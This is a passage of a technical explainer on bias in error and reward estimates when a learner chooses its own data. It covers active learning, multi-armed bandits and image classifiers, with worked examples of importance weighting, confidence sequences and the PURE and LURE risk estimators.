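# Shifting Data in Active Learning: Uncertainty Estimates Trained on Self-Selected Examples

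## How a learner that chooses its examples changes its data

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses the examples it learns from. The usual aim is to reduce labeling work. Recordings, documents and medical scans are plentiful, but a person has to attach the correct answer, or label, to each one. According to Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, transcribing speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording lasts, and marking the individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long. A learner that requests only the most useful labels needs fewer of them. In one of Settles's examples, a program learned to sort newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time if it had chosen the posts itself, and 73% of the time if they had been chosen at random.

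Standard methods for estimating a model's error assume that the examples are independent random draws from the population, the fixed distribution of inputs on which the model must ultimately perform. Self-selected data, whose inputs were picked by the learner's own rule, break that assumption. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth point out in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021) that the average error over such examples is in general a biased estimate of the average error over the population. Almost all earlier research on active learning had used this estimate anyway.

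### The acquisition loop

An active learner works in rounds. It fits a model to the examples labelled so far, then estimates how uncertain the model's prediction is for each candidate input, or how useful a label there would be. An acquisition rule uses these estimates to choose the next input. An annotator, a laboratory instrument or a simulator supplies the outcome, and the learner adds the new pair to its data and refits the model.

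The loop takes three main forms. In pool-based active learning, the candidates are a fixed collection of unlabelled inputs, and the aim is a model that predicts well across the population. In sequential optimisation, the aim is to find a single good input, such as the best mixture of chemicals or the best settings for a machine, and the model, called a surrogate, is only a substitute for an expensive experiment. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment according to a policy (a rule that assigns actions to situations) and receives rewards. The agent cannot pick its next situation freely, but every change of policy changes which situations it meets. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) treats all three as instances of one problem, in which a model that chooses its next datapoint changes the distribution of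 its own data, and the resulting shifts can accumulate over rounds.

This difference in aims affects how to judge any error estimate. An optimiser's poor model of bad settings may not matter to its user, but a classifier with a gap of the same size will get real cases wrong.

### Uncertainty, calibration and misspecification

A prediction can go wrong because the outcome is partly random, or because the model has not captured what there is to know. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, state the distinction in terms of error. The aleatoric uncertainty at an input is the expected error of the best possible predictor there, and no amount of data removes it. The epistemic uncertainty is whatever error the actual model makes beyond that, and more data or a better model could remove it. For squared error the two simply add up. If outcomes at an input x have mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x),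 a model that predicts f(x) has expected error

σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))².

If the noise variance is 9 and the prediction is off from the true mean by 2, the expected squared error is 13, of which 9 is aleatoric and 4 is epistemic.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the chosen model, so it is less firm than the formula suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) lists several mathematical quantities that researchers have called by each name, and argues that some popular ones estimate the removable part badly. Lahlou and colleagues' definition at least lets one compare an estimate with observed errors, provided one also has an estimate of the noise.

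The distinction matters for a learner with a limited labeling budget, because a label at a purely noisy input teaches it little. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) tested this on an image task where the exact epistemic uncertainty was available. For the same number of labels, choosing images by epistemic uncertainty gave a 1.6 times larger gain in accuracy than choosing by total uncertainty. Real learners can only estimate epistemic uncertainty, so their advantage will be smaller.

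A model is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches observed frequencies. For example, if it gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, rain falls on about 70% of them. The corresponding measure for intervals is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Both are averages over a set of inputs, so a model can do well on one set and poorly on another. Suppose a classifier reports 80% confidence everywhere, but is right 90% of the time on familiar inputs and 70% of the time on unfamiliar ones. It is perfectly calibrated on an even mixture of the two, but looks overconfident on the data of a learner that queries mostly unfamiliar inputs.

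Misspecification means that no model in the class considered matches the true relation between input and outcome. When a straight line is fitted to a curve, for example, more points determine the line's position more precisely but cannot make it bend. Many uncertainty estimates miss this kind of error entirely because they measure how much several plausible models disagree. Lahlou and colleagues observe that if every network in an ensemble (a set of networks trained separately on the same task) fails in the same way, the disagreement stays small and the estimate does not reveal the error.

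Self-selection makes a wrong model class more harmful because an active learner uses its model both to fit the data and to choose them, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025). David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) proposed several criteria for choosing data and acknowledged that their reliance on a correct set of hypotheses might be their main weakness. If the model class is correct, a learner can sample unevenly and still find the right curve, provided the points cover enough of the range to determine it. But if the learner fits a straight line to a curve, uneven sampling pulls the line towards the data in the regions it sampled most.

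Tang and colleagues split the population error of a fitted model into the error of the best model in the class, the distance between the fitted model and that best model, and a cross term between the two. The cross term can be negative, so an uneven dataset will sometimes push the fit in a direction that offsets the model's built-in error. An uneven dataset is therefore not always worse for training, even when it misrepresents the error.

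### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. A learner produces it whenever its acquisition rule favours some inputs over others. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model of citizens that, after many rounds of querying the most informative cases, ends up fitted to the citizens of New York. The labels are all correct, but the mix of citizens in the training data does not match the population.

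The model's error at a given input also changes every time the learner refits, and this moving error target has nothing to do with the mixture of inputs. Lahlou and colleagues ran into it when they trained a second model to predict the errors of a first: a large error at some input typically shrinks a great deal once that input and its outcome join the training data. An error recorded in round 5 is a fact about the model of round 5. By round 50 it may describe nothing that still exists. (The change need not be an improvement, either. Under misspecification, a refit that helps in one region can do damage in another.)

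Finally, the next input depends on the labels already seen. When a classifier of medical scans requests a label for a borderline case, the answer "tumour" moves the boundary between the classes one way and "healthy" moves it the other, so the label determines which group of scans the next query comes from. Two runs on the same pool can therefore end with different datasets because of a single label. Covariate shift that arises in this way, through the training data themselves, is called feedback covariate shift. Many standard guarantees do not apply under it because they require the examples to be at least exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. In self-selected data the order matters, since early labels determine which inputs come later.

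Each effect can occur without the others. A pollster who decides in advance to interview twice as many rural households has covariate shift, but doesn't fit a model between interviews or use the answers to choose the next household. A learner that labels random inputs and refits after each one has a moving error target, but no shift in its inputs. A learner that must finish with equal numbers of examples from every region, but uses the outcomes so far to choose the order, has dependent examples even though its final dataset is balanced.

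Together these effects give the learner a non-stationary stream, a sequence of examples whose distribution changes over time. The same term is often used for drift in the world, where the relation between input and outcome changes. A model of house prices, for example, goes out of date because the same house sells for more a year later, which makes the old labels wrong. In the setting that Prinster and colleagues analyse, that relation stays fixed, so labels from the first round are as valid as those from the last. Discarding old data is therefore sensible under drift, but under self-selection it may remove the only evidence about regions that the learner has stopped sampling.

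*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) considers a case in between, where a population is made up of hidden groups, each with its own relation between input and label, and the proportions of the groups change when the model is deployed. Each group stays the same, but the relation across the whole population can change, and a correction based only on the inputs would miss that change.

The term "non-stationary kernel" refers to an assumption about the shape of a function, not to data that change over time. A Gaussian process, a common surrogate model, predicts an outcome from the outcomes at similar inputs, and its kernel specifies how strongly the outcomes at any two inputs vary together. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between the inputs, as exp(−(x − x′)²) does. A non-stationary kernel allows the outcome to vary quickly in one region and slowly in another.

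### Where acquisition rules send their queries

Rules that favour uncertain inputs tend to select unusual ones. The best-studied example is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which scores an input by how much its label should reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. The score is high where plausible versions of the model make different predictions, and these differences tend to be largest where data are scarce. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) shows a one-dimensional case in which the score keeps rising with distance from the training data, so the highest-scoring query lies at plus or minus infinity.

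*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proves an extreme case of this. A user wants predictions only between 0 and 1 from a Gaussian process with the stationary kernel above, and the learner observes outcomes at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the whole function goes to infinity, while the information gained about the interval of interest goes to zero, because each observation is informative about a remote part of the function. In the paper's experiments, BALD also became less accurate as the pool grew, because a larger pool from the same source contains more unusual inputs to choose from. The paper proposes scoring an input by how much its label would reveal about predictions at randomly drawn target inputs, so the user must specify beforehand which inputs matter.

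Learners that generate their own queries can produce unrealistic inputs. Settles describes an experiment by Baum and Lang in which a network learning handwritten characters generated many images for human labellers that contained no recognisable symbol. The simplest uncertainty-based rule instead picks the input whose label the current model is least certain about, so its queries gather along the boundary between classes. Those inputs may be ordinary, but their distribution still differs from the population's.

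Rules that favour reward tend to do the opposite. Once an optimiser has found a good region, its surrogate predicts good outcomes there, so the next query will fall there too unless the rule gives uncertainty a large weight. *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) studied this in tuning machine-learning systems, using a rule that weighs predicted performance against uncertainty by an adjustable factor. It found that efficient optimisers oversample the promising regions, and that the surrogate is usually more accurate and more certain there than elsewhere. In a physical application, *Batch Bayesian optimization of attosecond betatron pulses from laser wakefield acceleration* (2026), the surrogate's uncertainty was likewise very low around the best setting found and in narrow regions around other settings already tried.

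Whether a learner's recorded errors overstate or understate its error on the population depends on how it chooses examples. If it chooses inputs it is uncertain about, it meets many that its model handles badly, so the errors it records at each query tend to be too high. A learner that seeks reward spends most of its time in situations it has already practised, and its recorded errors tend to be too low.

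### A worked example with ten cells

In an invented example of the reward-seeking pattern, the inputs fall into ten cells that occur equally often in the population. The model's true error is 1 in each of the two cells with the highest reward and 4 in each of the other eight. The learner takes one example from every cell and then 30 more from the two high-reward cells. Those two cells' share of the data rises from 20% (2 of 10) to 80% (32 of 40).

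| Inputs | Calculation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 collected examples | (32 × 1 + 8 × 4) / 40 | 1.6 |
| The population | (2 × 1 + 8 × 4) / 10 | 3.4 |
| The next query, in a high-reward cell | 1 | 1 |

All three figures are correct, but we can judge whether an error estimate is right only if we know which inputs it is meant to cover. Someone who reports 1.6 as the error on the population gives less than half the true value, and someone who reports it as the error at the next query gives a value 60% too high.

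Importance weights convert an average over one distribution into an average over another. An input's importance weight is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced the data. For the population, the high-reward cells get a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and the others get 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weighted average is (32 × 0.25 × 1 + 8 × 4 × 4) / 40 = 3.4, which matches the population average. For the next query, the weights are 1.25 and 0, and the weighted average of the same 40 examples is 1.

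The correction makes the estimate less precise. Eight examples now carry 80% of the total weight, and the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares) gives 1,600 / 130, or about 12 examples instead of 40. If one of the eight recorded errors had been 14 instead of 4, the weighted estimate would have risen from 3.4 to 4.4. Large weights also loosen theoretical guarantees. Tang and colleagues derive an upper limit on population error that is proportional to the largest such weight, here 4, and their derivation assumes independent training examples, which this learner does not have.

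Weights cannot correct for regions with no data. Farquhar and colleagues require every candidate to have some chance of selection, because otherwise a bias remains. If the learner had skipped the eight low-reward cells, or deleted its ten oldest examples to guard against drift, no weighting of the remaining examples would have recovered 3.4.

The example also assumes that the learner knows which cells have the highest rewards. A real learner would infer this from its first ten outcomes, and a lucky draw could lead it to take the other 30 examples from different cells. The weights would then depend on the labels. The example keeps the model fixed, too. Suppose a final refit on all 40 examples halves the error in the eight low-reward cells, from 4 to 2. The recorded errors for those cells remain at 4 and the weighted average of the records remains at 3.4, while the population error of the new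 model is (2 × 1 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 1.8.

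## Average rewards in a bandit experiment

Self-selection can bias even a simple average. The standard setting for studying this is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner has a fixed set of options, called arms, each with its own fixed reward distribution. In each round, the learner pulls one arm and sees only a random reward from that arm. Its goal is usually to collect as much reward as possible, so it shifts its pulls towards arms that have given high rewards. A clinical trial that assigns more patients to the treatment that seems to be working has the same structure.

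After the experiment, the obvious estimate of how good an arm is is its sample mean, the total reward from that arm divided by the number of times the learner pulled it. Each arm has its own estimate, so the mix of arms in the data does not matter, and there is no model whose error changes with every refit. The one remaining complication is that the number of rewards in each average depends on the rewards themselves.

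### Two arms and three pulls

Suppose arms A and B each give a reward of 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. The learner pulls each arm once, then uses its third and last pull on the arm that gave the higher reward, tossing a fair coin if they tied. The first two pulls have four equally likely outcomes.

| First reward from A | First reward from B | Third pull | Expected final mean of A |
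|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A or B, by coin toss | (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | A | (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | B | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | A or B, by coin toss | (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125 |

The average of the last column is 0.4375, although the true mean is 0.5. By symmetry, the same holds for B.

The bias comes from the two rows in which the arms differ. If the learner had tossed a coin in those rows too, A's expected means would have been 0.875 and 0.125, and the overall average would have been exactly 0.5. Instead, the learner pulls A again after a lucky start, which lowers A's expected average, but not after an unlucky start, so A's average stays at 0.

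The rewards themselves are fair. A gets 1.5 pulls on average and pays 0.75 in total on average, and 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5. Someone who repeated the experiment many times and pooled all of A's rewards would therefore recover the true mean. The bias appears when each run's average counts equally, because the runs with low averages tend to have fewer pulls. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the general formula:

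bias = −Cov(sample mean, number of pulls) / E[number of pulls].

In the example the covariance is 0.09375, and dividing it by 1.5 gives the missing 0.0625.

### When the bias is negative, and how large it gets

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved the result more generally. They assume that a learner that would pull an arm given some history would also pull it if that arm's average had been higher and everything else the same. They also assume that when the learner does not pull an arm, that arm's past rewards do not affect which of the others it pulls. Under these assumptions, the expected sample mean of each arm at a fixed time is at most its true mean. The two means are equal only if the number of times the learner pulls the arm does not depend on that arm's own rewards. With two arms, the first assumption is enough.

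Most of the common bandit algorithms qualify. A greedy learner always pulls the arm with the highest average so far, and an ε-greedy learner does the same except for a small share of random pulls. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each average, larger for arms with fewer pulls, and choose the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far.

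The bias can be large in short experiments. Nie and colleagues simulated two arms with true means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After 16 pulls, the bias was −0.25 under ε-greedy, −0.29 under a UCB algorithm called lil'UCB and −0.32 under the greedy rule. Each bias is at least as large in magnitude as the difference between the two true means. With five arms and 40 pulls, the bias ranged from −0.27 to −0.37.

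More data reduces the bias only if the learner returns to arms it has neglected. Under ε-greedy the bias nearly disappeared in long runs, but under the greedy rule it was still −0.2 after 1,000 pulls, because that rule can abandon an arm after a few bad rewards and never correct its estimate. The bias also depends on how an arm compares with the others. An arm that is much worse than the others gets few pulls whether its first rewards are slightly lucky or unlucky, so chance has less influence on its sample size.

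The averages in a given experiment need not all be too low. In another of the simulations, with five arms and 100 pulls, the greedy rule produced five averages that were all below their true means in 8% of runs, and none that were below in 2%. If the five averages were independent and unbiased, with symmetric errors, each of these outcomes would occur in about 3% of runs.

The theorem applies at a fixed time, and the bias can go the other way if good results end an experiment early. Shin and colleagues describe a learner that alternates between two arms and stops when the first arm gives a reward of 1. If that arm's true mean is one half, its expected sample mean is about 0.69. When the arm's first pull gives a 1, the run stops with an average of 1, and no later pulls can lower it.

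### The optimiser's curse

People who run such experiments often care most about the arm with the highest estimated reward, and that estimate tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in the context of business decisions. An analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate is disappointed on average, even if each estimate was unbiased before the choice. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest illustration, in which three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. The highest estimate usually has a favourable error, so choosing by estimate also selects for such errors.

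The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because a lucky error is then less likely to determine which option ranks first. This finding still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results.

The two-arm example produces both the curse and the negative bias, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose the learner reports whichever arm has the higher final mean. If both first rewards were 1, the higher mean is always 1, because at least one arm has received only 1s. If only one was 1, the higher mean is 0.75 on average, and if neither was, it is 0.25. The reported mean is therefore (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.6875 on average. The lower mean averages 0.1875. The average of these two figures is 0.4375, which is the expected final mean of an arm chosen in advance.

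Estimating the average reward of arm A is therefore different from estimating that of the arm that looks best. Over many runs, including both those arm A wins and those it loses, its underestimates outweigh its overestimates. The arm that looks best is A in some runs and B in others, and it is always the one with the higher observed average, a selection that favors overestimates.

Shin and colleagues analyze sampling, stopping and choosing which arm to report in one framework. They consider how an experiment would change if one reward of an arm were higher and all other potential rewards stayed the same. If the higher reward can only make the learner pull that arm more often, and the stopping time and reported arm are fixed in advance, the bias of the arm's average reward is negative or zero. If it can only make the experiment stop sooner, or only make the arm more likely to be reported,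 the bias is positive or zero. When a design combines these effects, the net bias can have either sign.

They determined the sign of the bias for lil'UCB, which combines all three. When used to find the best arm, the algorithm keeps pulling arms until one has received a large enough share of all pulls, then reports that arm. The reported arm's average is biased upwards for any number of arms. Nie and colleagues found a negative bias for the same algorithm, but for arms specified in advance and after a fixed number of pulls. An analyst who has read only about the negative bias could wrongly treat the reported arm's average as a cautious estimate.

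The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian: combine each estimate with a prior expectation about what such options are usually worth. If true values vary around m with variance τ² and an estimate x has error variance s², both normally distributed, the adjusted value is

m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²).

With m = 0 and equal variances, an estimate of 0.85 becomes 0.425. The adjustment removes the expected disappointment if the prior describes the options correctly, but choosing a good prior is hard. When there are many similar options, the analyst can estimate m and τ² from them.

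### Why large samples may not save a confidence interval

An ordinary 95% confidence interval for a mean extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the sample mean. With a fixed number of independent rewards, the sample mean's error divided by its standard error approximately follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and the approximation improves as the sample grows. Choosing arms based on earlier rewards can shift the centre of that distribution and change its shape, and a larger experiment does not always remove these effects.

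Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, illustrate this with an experiment that adapts only once. Its two arms have the same normal distribution of rewards, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the first half of T rounds, the learner picks each arm with probability 50%. In each remaining round, it picks the arm with the higher average from the first half with probability 90%. By the end, that arm has received about 70% of all pulls.

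The arm that trailed at half-time ends with an average about half a standard error too low. The leader's average is about a third of a standard error too high, because its extra pulls reduce the effect of its early luck but don't remove it. For an arm named in advance, the overall bias is about −0.27/√T, while the standard error is 1.2/√T if that arm led and 1.8/√T if it trailed. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bias and the interval are both a tenth as large, so the bias is just as important relative to the interval.

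*Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that the sample mean's error becomes normal as the experiment gets longer if the learner makes its one decision after a fixed number of rounds, or after a share of the rounds that shrinks towards zero. In both cases, the chance early results that influence the decision become a negligible part of the data. If the learner decides at the halfway point, they are never negligible, and the error stays non-normal however long the experiment runs.

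In 1982, Lai and Wei introduced a condition called stability, which covers more complicated algorithms. As *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) explains, an algorithm is stable if each arm's number of pulls grows without limit and its ratio to some sequence fixed in advance tends to 1. Ordinary confidence intervals are then valid in large samples. The half-time design fails this condition because an arm's share of pulls can end near 70% or 30%, and nobody can know in advance which. A related failure occurs in contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information about each case before choosing an arm. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) includes a numerical example in which a policy that never converges produces estimates that are not normally distributed.

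Stability guarantees the right answer eventually, but that can take a very long time. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the bias for UCB1, a standard stable algorithm whose bonus for an arm with n pulls at time t is √(2 log t / n). When several arms tie for best, the bias in each one's average reward, measured in standard errors, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds. For example, with three tied arms whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.99, a one-sided test of whether an arm's mean is below its true value should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. According to their formula, it does so 6.8% of the time after 1,000 rounds and still about 6.6% after 10,000.

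The average reward of a single best arm has almost no bias under UCB1, and the main problem with a clearly inferior arm is that it has few pulls. For tied arms with normal rewards, a two-sided interval covers the true mean about as often as it should, because the errors on its two sides cancel to a first approximation. When it misses, the true mean is more often above the interval than below it.

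Wang and colleagues also found a trade-off between bias and regret, which is the expected reward lost by not always pulling a best arm. Within the UCB family, for any arm that is not the single best one, the bias measured in standard errors is inversely proportional to the square root of regret. Halving this bias by exploring more therefore roughly quadruples regret.

### Corrections and what they cost

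An analyst who knows how the learner made its choices can reweight the rewards. In inverse-probability weighting, each observed reward of an arm counts in inverse proportion to the probability with which the learner picked that arm in that round. If Y(t) is the reward in round t and e(t) is the probability of picking arm A given everything seen before, the estimate for A is

(1/T) × the sum of Y(t) / e(t) over the rounds in which the learner pulled A.

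These are importance weights like those in the ten-cell example, except that they change from round to round. In the half-time design, a reward from the first half gets a weight of 2. In the second half, the weight is 1.1 if A is the leader and 10 if it is not, so a trailing arm's few later rewards count heavily and offset its unlucky start. The estimate is unbiased. It divides by the fixed number T, whereas the sample mean divides by the number of pulls, which depends on chance.

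Weighting requires choices to be randomised with known probabilities, and every arm must always have some chance of being picked. UCB1 and the greedy rule do not meet these requirements because they choose deterministically except when breaking ties. In the three-pull example, the arm that loses the first comparison has no chance of getting the third pull, so weighting cannot correct its average.

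Weighting can greatly reduce precision. In Nie and colleagues' short ε-greedy simulations, it raised the mean squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times that of the biased sample mean. Weighting also doesn't restore a normal distribution. In the half-time design, the second half contributes nine times as much variance when the arm trailed as when it led. The estimate's distribution is therefore a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, and the usual interval fits neither.

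Hadad and colleagues keep the weighting but control this variance. They first replace each raw reward with a score that starts from a running estimate of the arm's mean and applies the inverse probability only to the reward's deviation from it. They then average the scores with a second set of weights, chosen so that the total variance no longer depends on which arm led. The simplest version multiplies each score by √e(t). In the half-time design, this reduces the factor on a late deviation from 10 to about 3.2 for a trailing arm and from 1.1 to 1.05 for a leading arm. A small bias returns because the weights no longer add to a fixed number, but it vanishes in large samples, and the error divided by its estimated standard error becomes normally distributed.

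The method allows the probability of picking an arm to decline over time, but only more slowly than 1/t, so the learner has to pull poor arms more often than the algorithms with the lowest regret would. The analyst must also fix the length of the experiment in advance. In simulations with three arms and up to 100,000 rounds, the method's intervals had roughly the right coverage, even for an inferior arm pulled only about 50 times. Ordinary intervals around the sample mean had far too little coverage when the arms' average rewards were equal or close. When the average rewards were far apart, the sample mean still often had the smaller squared error, so the better method depends on whether the user needs an accurate estimate or a reliable interval.

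Confidence sequences don't use the selection probabilities. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) define one as a sequence of intervals that are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true mean, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing it at any one sample size chosen in advance.

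This is enough to handle adaptive sampling. We can picture each arm's rewards as a list written before the experiment starts, with the learner deciding only how far down the list to read. If the intervals for all lengths are correct, the interval at the length where the learner stops is correct too, whatever the reason for stopping. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the arms extends the guarantee to all of them at once, including whichever arm looks best at the end.

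The intervals are wider because they must guard against error at every sample size. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, one classical formula gives a half-width after n pulls of

√((n + 100) × ln((n + 100) / 0.25)) / n,

where the user can replace the constant 100 (and with it 0.25, which is 100 × 0.05²) to make the intervals tightest at a different sample size. After 1,000 pulls the half-width is 0.096, compared with 0.062 for an ordinary interval. After 10,000 pulls the figures are 0.033 and 0.020. The user must also know something about the rewards beforehand, such as their range or a limit on their variance. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) relaxes that requirement with a version that estimates the variance from the data, in exchange for a guarantee that holds only approximately. Since UCB algorithms already rely on bounds of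 this kind, an analyst could simply reuse them, but Bibaut and Kallus warn that they are generally very wide, because their designers chose them to prove regret guarantees rather than to give tight intervals.

Other corrections change how the learner collects its data. It can draw two rewards at each pull, using one to guide its choices and the other only for estimation. This removes the bias but leaves only half the data for the final estimate. Another option is to make the learner more stable. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) presents modified algorithms for which ordinary normal intervals are valid, but their regret is higher by a factor that grows like a power of log T. It also proves that some increase is unavoidable because no stable algorithm can reach the best possible growth rate of regret, which is proportional to √T.

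Medical researchers have tested for some of these problems much more often than others. In *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, Song, Williams and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies from health research and biostatistics in which earlier outcomes influenced who received which treatment. Among the studies for which each measure was relevant, 23 of 32 had calculated the false positive rate, but only 8 of 35 had measured the bias of their estimates and 5 of 12 had measured the coverage of their intervals.

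## Error estimates in active learning of image classifiers

An image classifier's error, unlike a bandit's separate estimates for each arm, is a single average over every kind of image it might be given. Acquisition rules for classifiers mostly favour difficult images, so the average error on the labelled images usually overstates the classifier's overall error. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a correction for this bias. They also looked at the 15 most-cited papers that had built on an influential 2017 study of active learning with images, and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

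Suppose the pool holds N images and the learner labels M of them. A loss function scores each prediction against the true label. Classifiers usually use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so the loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The risk is the expected loss on the population. When the learner actively chooses the images, the average loss on them is a biased estimate of the risk, even for a model fixed beforehand, and increasing M and N in proportion does not remove the bias.

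### From a disagreement score to a sampling probability

The networks in the paper are Bayesian, which means that training produces a probability distribution over the network's parameters. One can draw many plausible versions of the network from this distribution, and BALD measures how much they disagree about an image. The score is

H(average of the versions' predictions) − average of H(each version's prediction),

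where H is the entropy of a set of class probabilities. Entropy is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely.

Suppose an image could be a 3 or an 8. If half of the versions give 90% to 3 and the other half give 90% to 8, the averaged prediction is 50/50 and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If every version gives 50/50, both terms are 1 bit and the score is zero. The image is then ambiguous, and knowing its label would not help determine which version is right.

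BALD normally picks the image with the highest score, which leaves all the others with no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues turn the choice into a lottery in which image i has probability

q(i) = exp(T × s(i)) / the sum of exp(T × s(j)) over all unlabelled images j,

where s is the BALD score and T is a constant that sets how closely the lottery follows the ranking. At T = 0 the draw is completely random. The main experiments used T = 10,000, at which an advantage of 0.001 in score makes an image about 22,000 times as likely to come up. Much smaller values made the choices almost random, and so did probabilities simply proportional to the scores.

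### Four losses and one label

A pool of four images is enough to show the bias and its correction. A fixed model has losses of 4, 2, 1 and 1 on them, with a mean of 2. The learner draws one image with probability proportional to its loss.

| Loss drawn | Probability q | Weight 1 / (4q) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 (either image) | 1/8 each | 2 | 2 |

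The unweighted loss has an expected value of 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/8 = 2.75, which is more than a third too high. The weighted loss is exactly 2 whichever image comes up.

No real learner could sample like this, because it would need to know the losses before it had the labels. But the example shows that weighting can reduce variance as well as bias. A good acquisition rule gives high losses low weights, so the weighted losses vary less than the raw ones, whereas a bad rule makes them vary more. If the images with losses of 4 and 2 each had a probability of 1/8 and the other two each had 3/8, the weighted loss would still average 2 over many runs, but in a single run it would be 8, 4 or 0.67.

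### Why plain importance weighting fails after the first draw

The simple correction fails because an active learner does not label the same image twice. Suppose the first draw was the image with a loss of 4. The remaining losses of 2, 1 and 1 add up to 4, and the learner draws from them with probabilities q of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The weight 1/(4q) now turns each of these losses into 1, which is their sum divided by four and no longer includes the image already drawn. The average of the two weighted losses is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 instead of 2, and its expected value over all possible first draws is 1.66.

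Plain importance weighting falls further below the true mean as the pool empties. If a learner labelled an entire large pool in random order, the estimate would be about half the true mean. An earlier method avoided the problem by allowing repeat draws, but the learner then has to train on duplicates. The problem also does not occur when images come one at a time from an endless stream and the learner only decides whether to label each one.

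Farquhar and colleagues instead add back the losses that have dropped out. Write L(m) for the loss on the image drawn at step m, and q(m) for the probability with which the rule picked it from the images still unlabelled. Their plain unbiased risk estimator (PURE) is the average of M terms, one for each step:

a(m) = L(m) / (N × q(m)) + (the sum of all losses drawn before step m) / N.

In the example, the second term becomes 1 + 4/4 = 2. Each term is an unbiased estimate, but PURE gives early draws too much influence because their losses reappear in every later term. If a learner labels 50 of 100 images uniformly at random, the first has a weight of 1.49 and the last 0.51, although the best weight for each is 1.

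The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) corrects this imbalance:

LURE = (1/M) × the sum of v(m) × L(m) over the M draws, with

v(m) = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q(m)) − 1].

Just before draw m, N − m + 1 images are unlabelled, so (N − m + 1) × q(m) is the image's chance of selection divided by its chance in a random draw. If the two chances are equal, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If the image was more likely to be selected than in a random draw, the bracket is negative and the weight is below 1. The factor in front of the bracket shrinks the corrections as the labelled share grows, and once the whole pool is labelled, LURE is the ordinary average. After two draws in the example, v(1) is 2/3 and v(2) is 2/3 if the second loss is 2 or 4/3 if it is 1, so LURE equals 2 in both cases.

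Both estimators require every remaining image to have a non-zero chance of selection at every step. If the rule never picks certain images, the estimate is too low by the sum of their losses divided by N. A learner that could never draw the two images with a loss of 1 would estimate 1.5 on average. The BALD lottery meets the requirement, as does a rule that occasionally picks at random, like an ε-greedy bandit. A tiny chance satisfies the theorem but helps little in practice, because the image will be missing from almost every run and will have an enormous weight in the rare run that includes it.

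The proofs also assume that the model does not depend on the labelled images. This is true when someone tests a finished classifier, but false during training.

### A straight line and a neural network

The paper's experiments cover both uses. In the simpler experiment, the learner fits a straight line to data from a pool of 101 points. Five points lie near x = −1, and the rest form two larger clusters between 0 and 1.5. The true outcome is zero for negative x and follows a wavy, rising curve for positive x, so no line fits it. The acquisition rule favours points far from those already labelled and therefore oversamples the small cluster.

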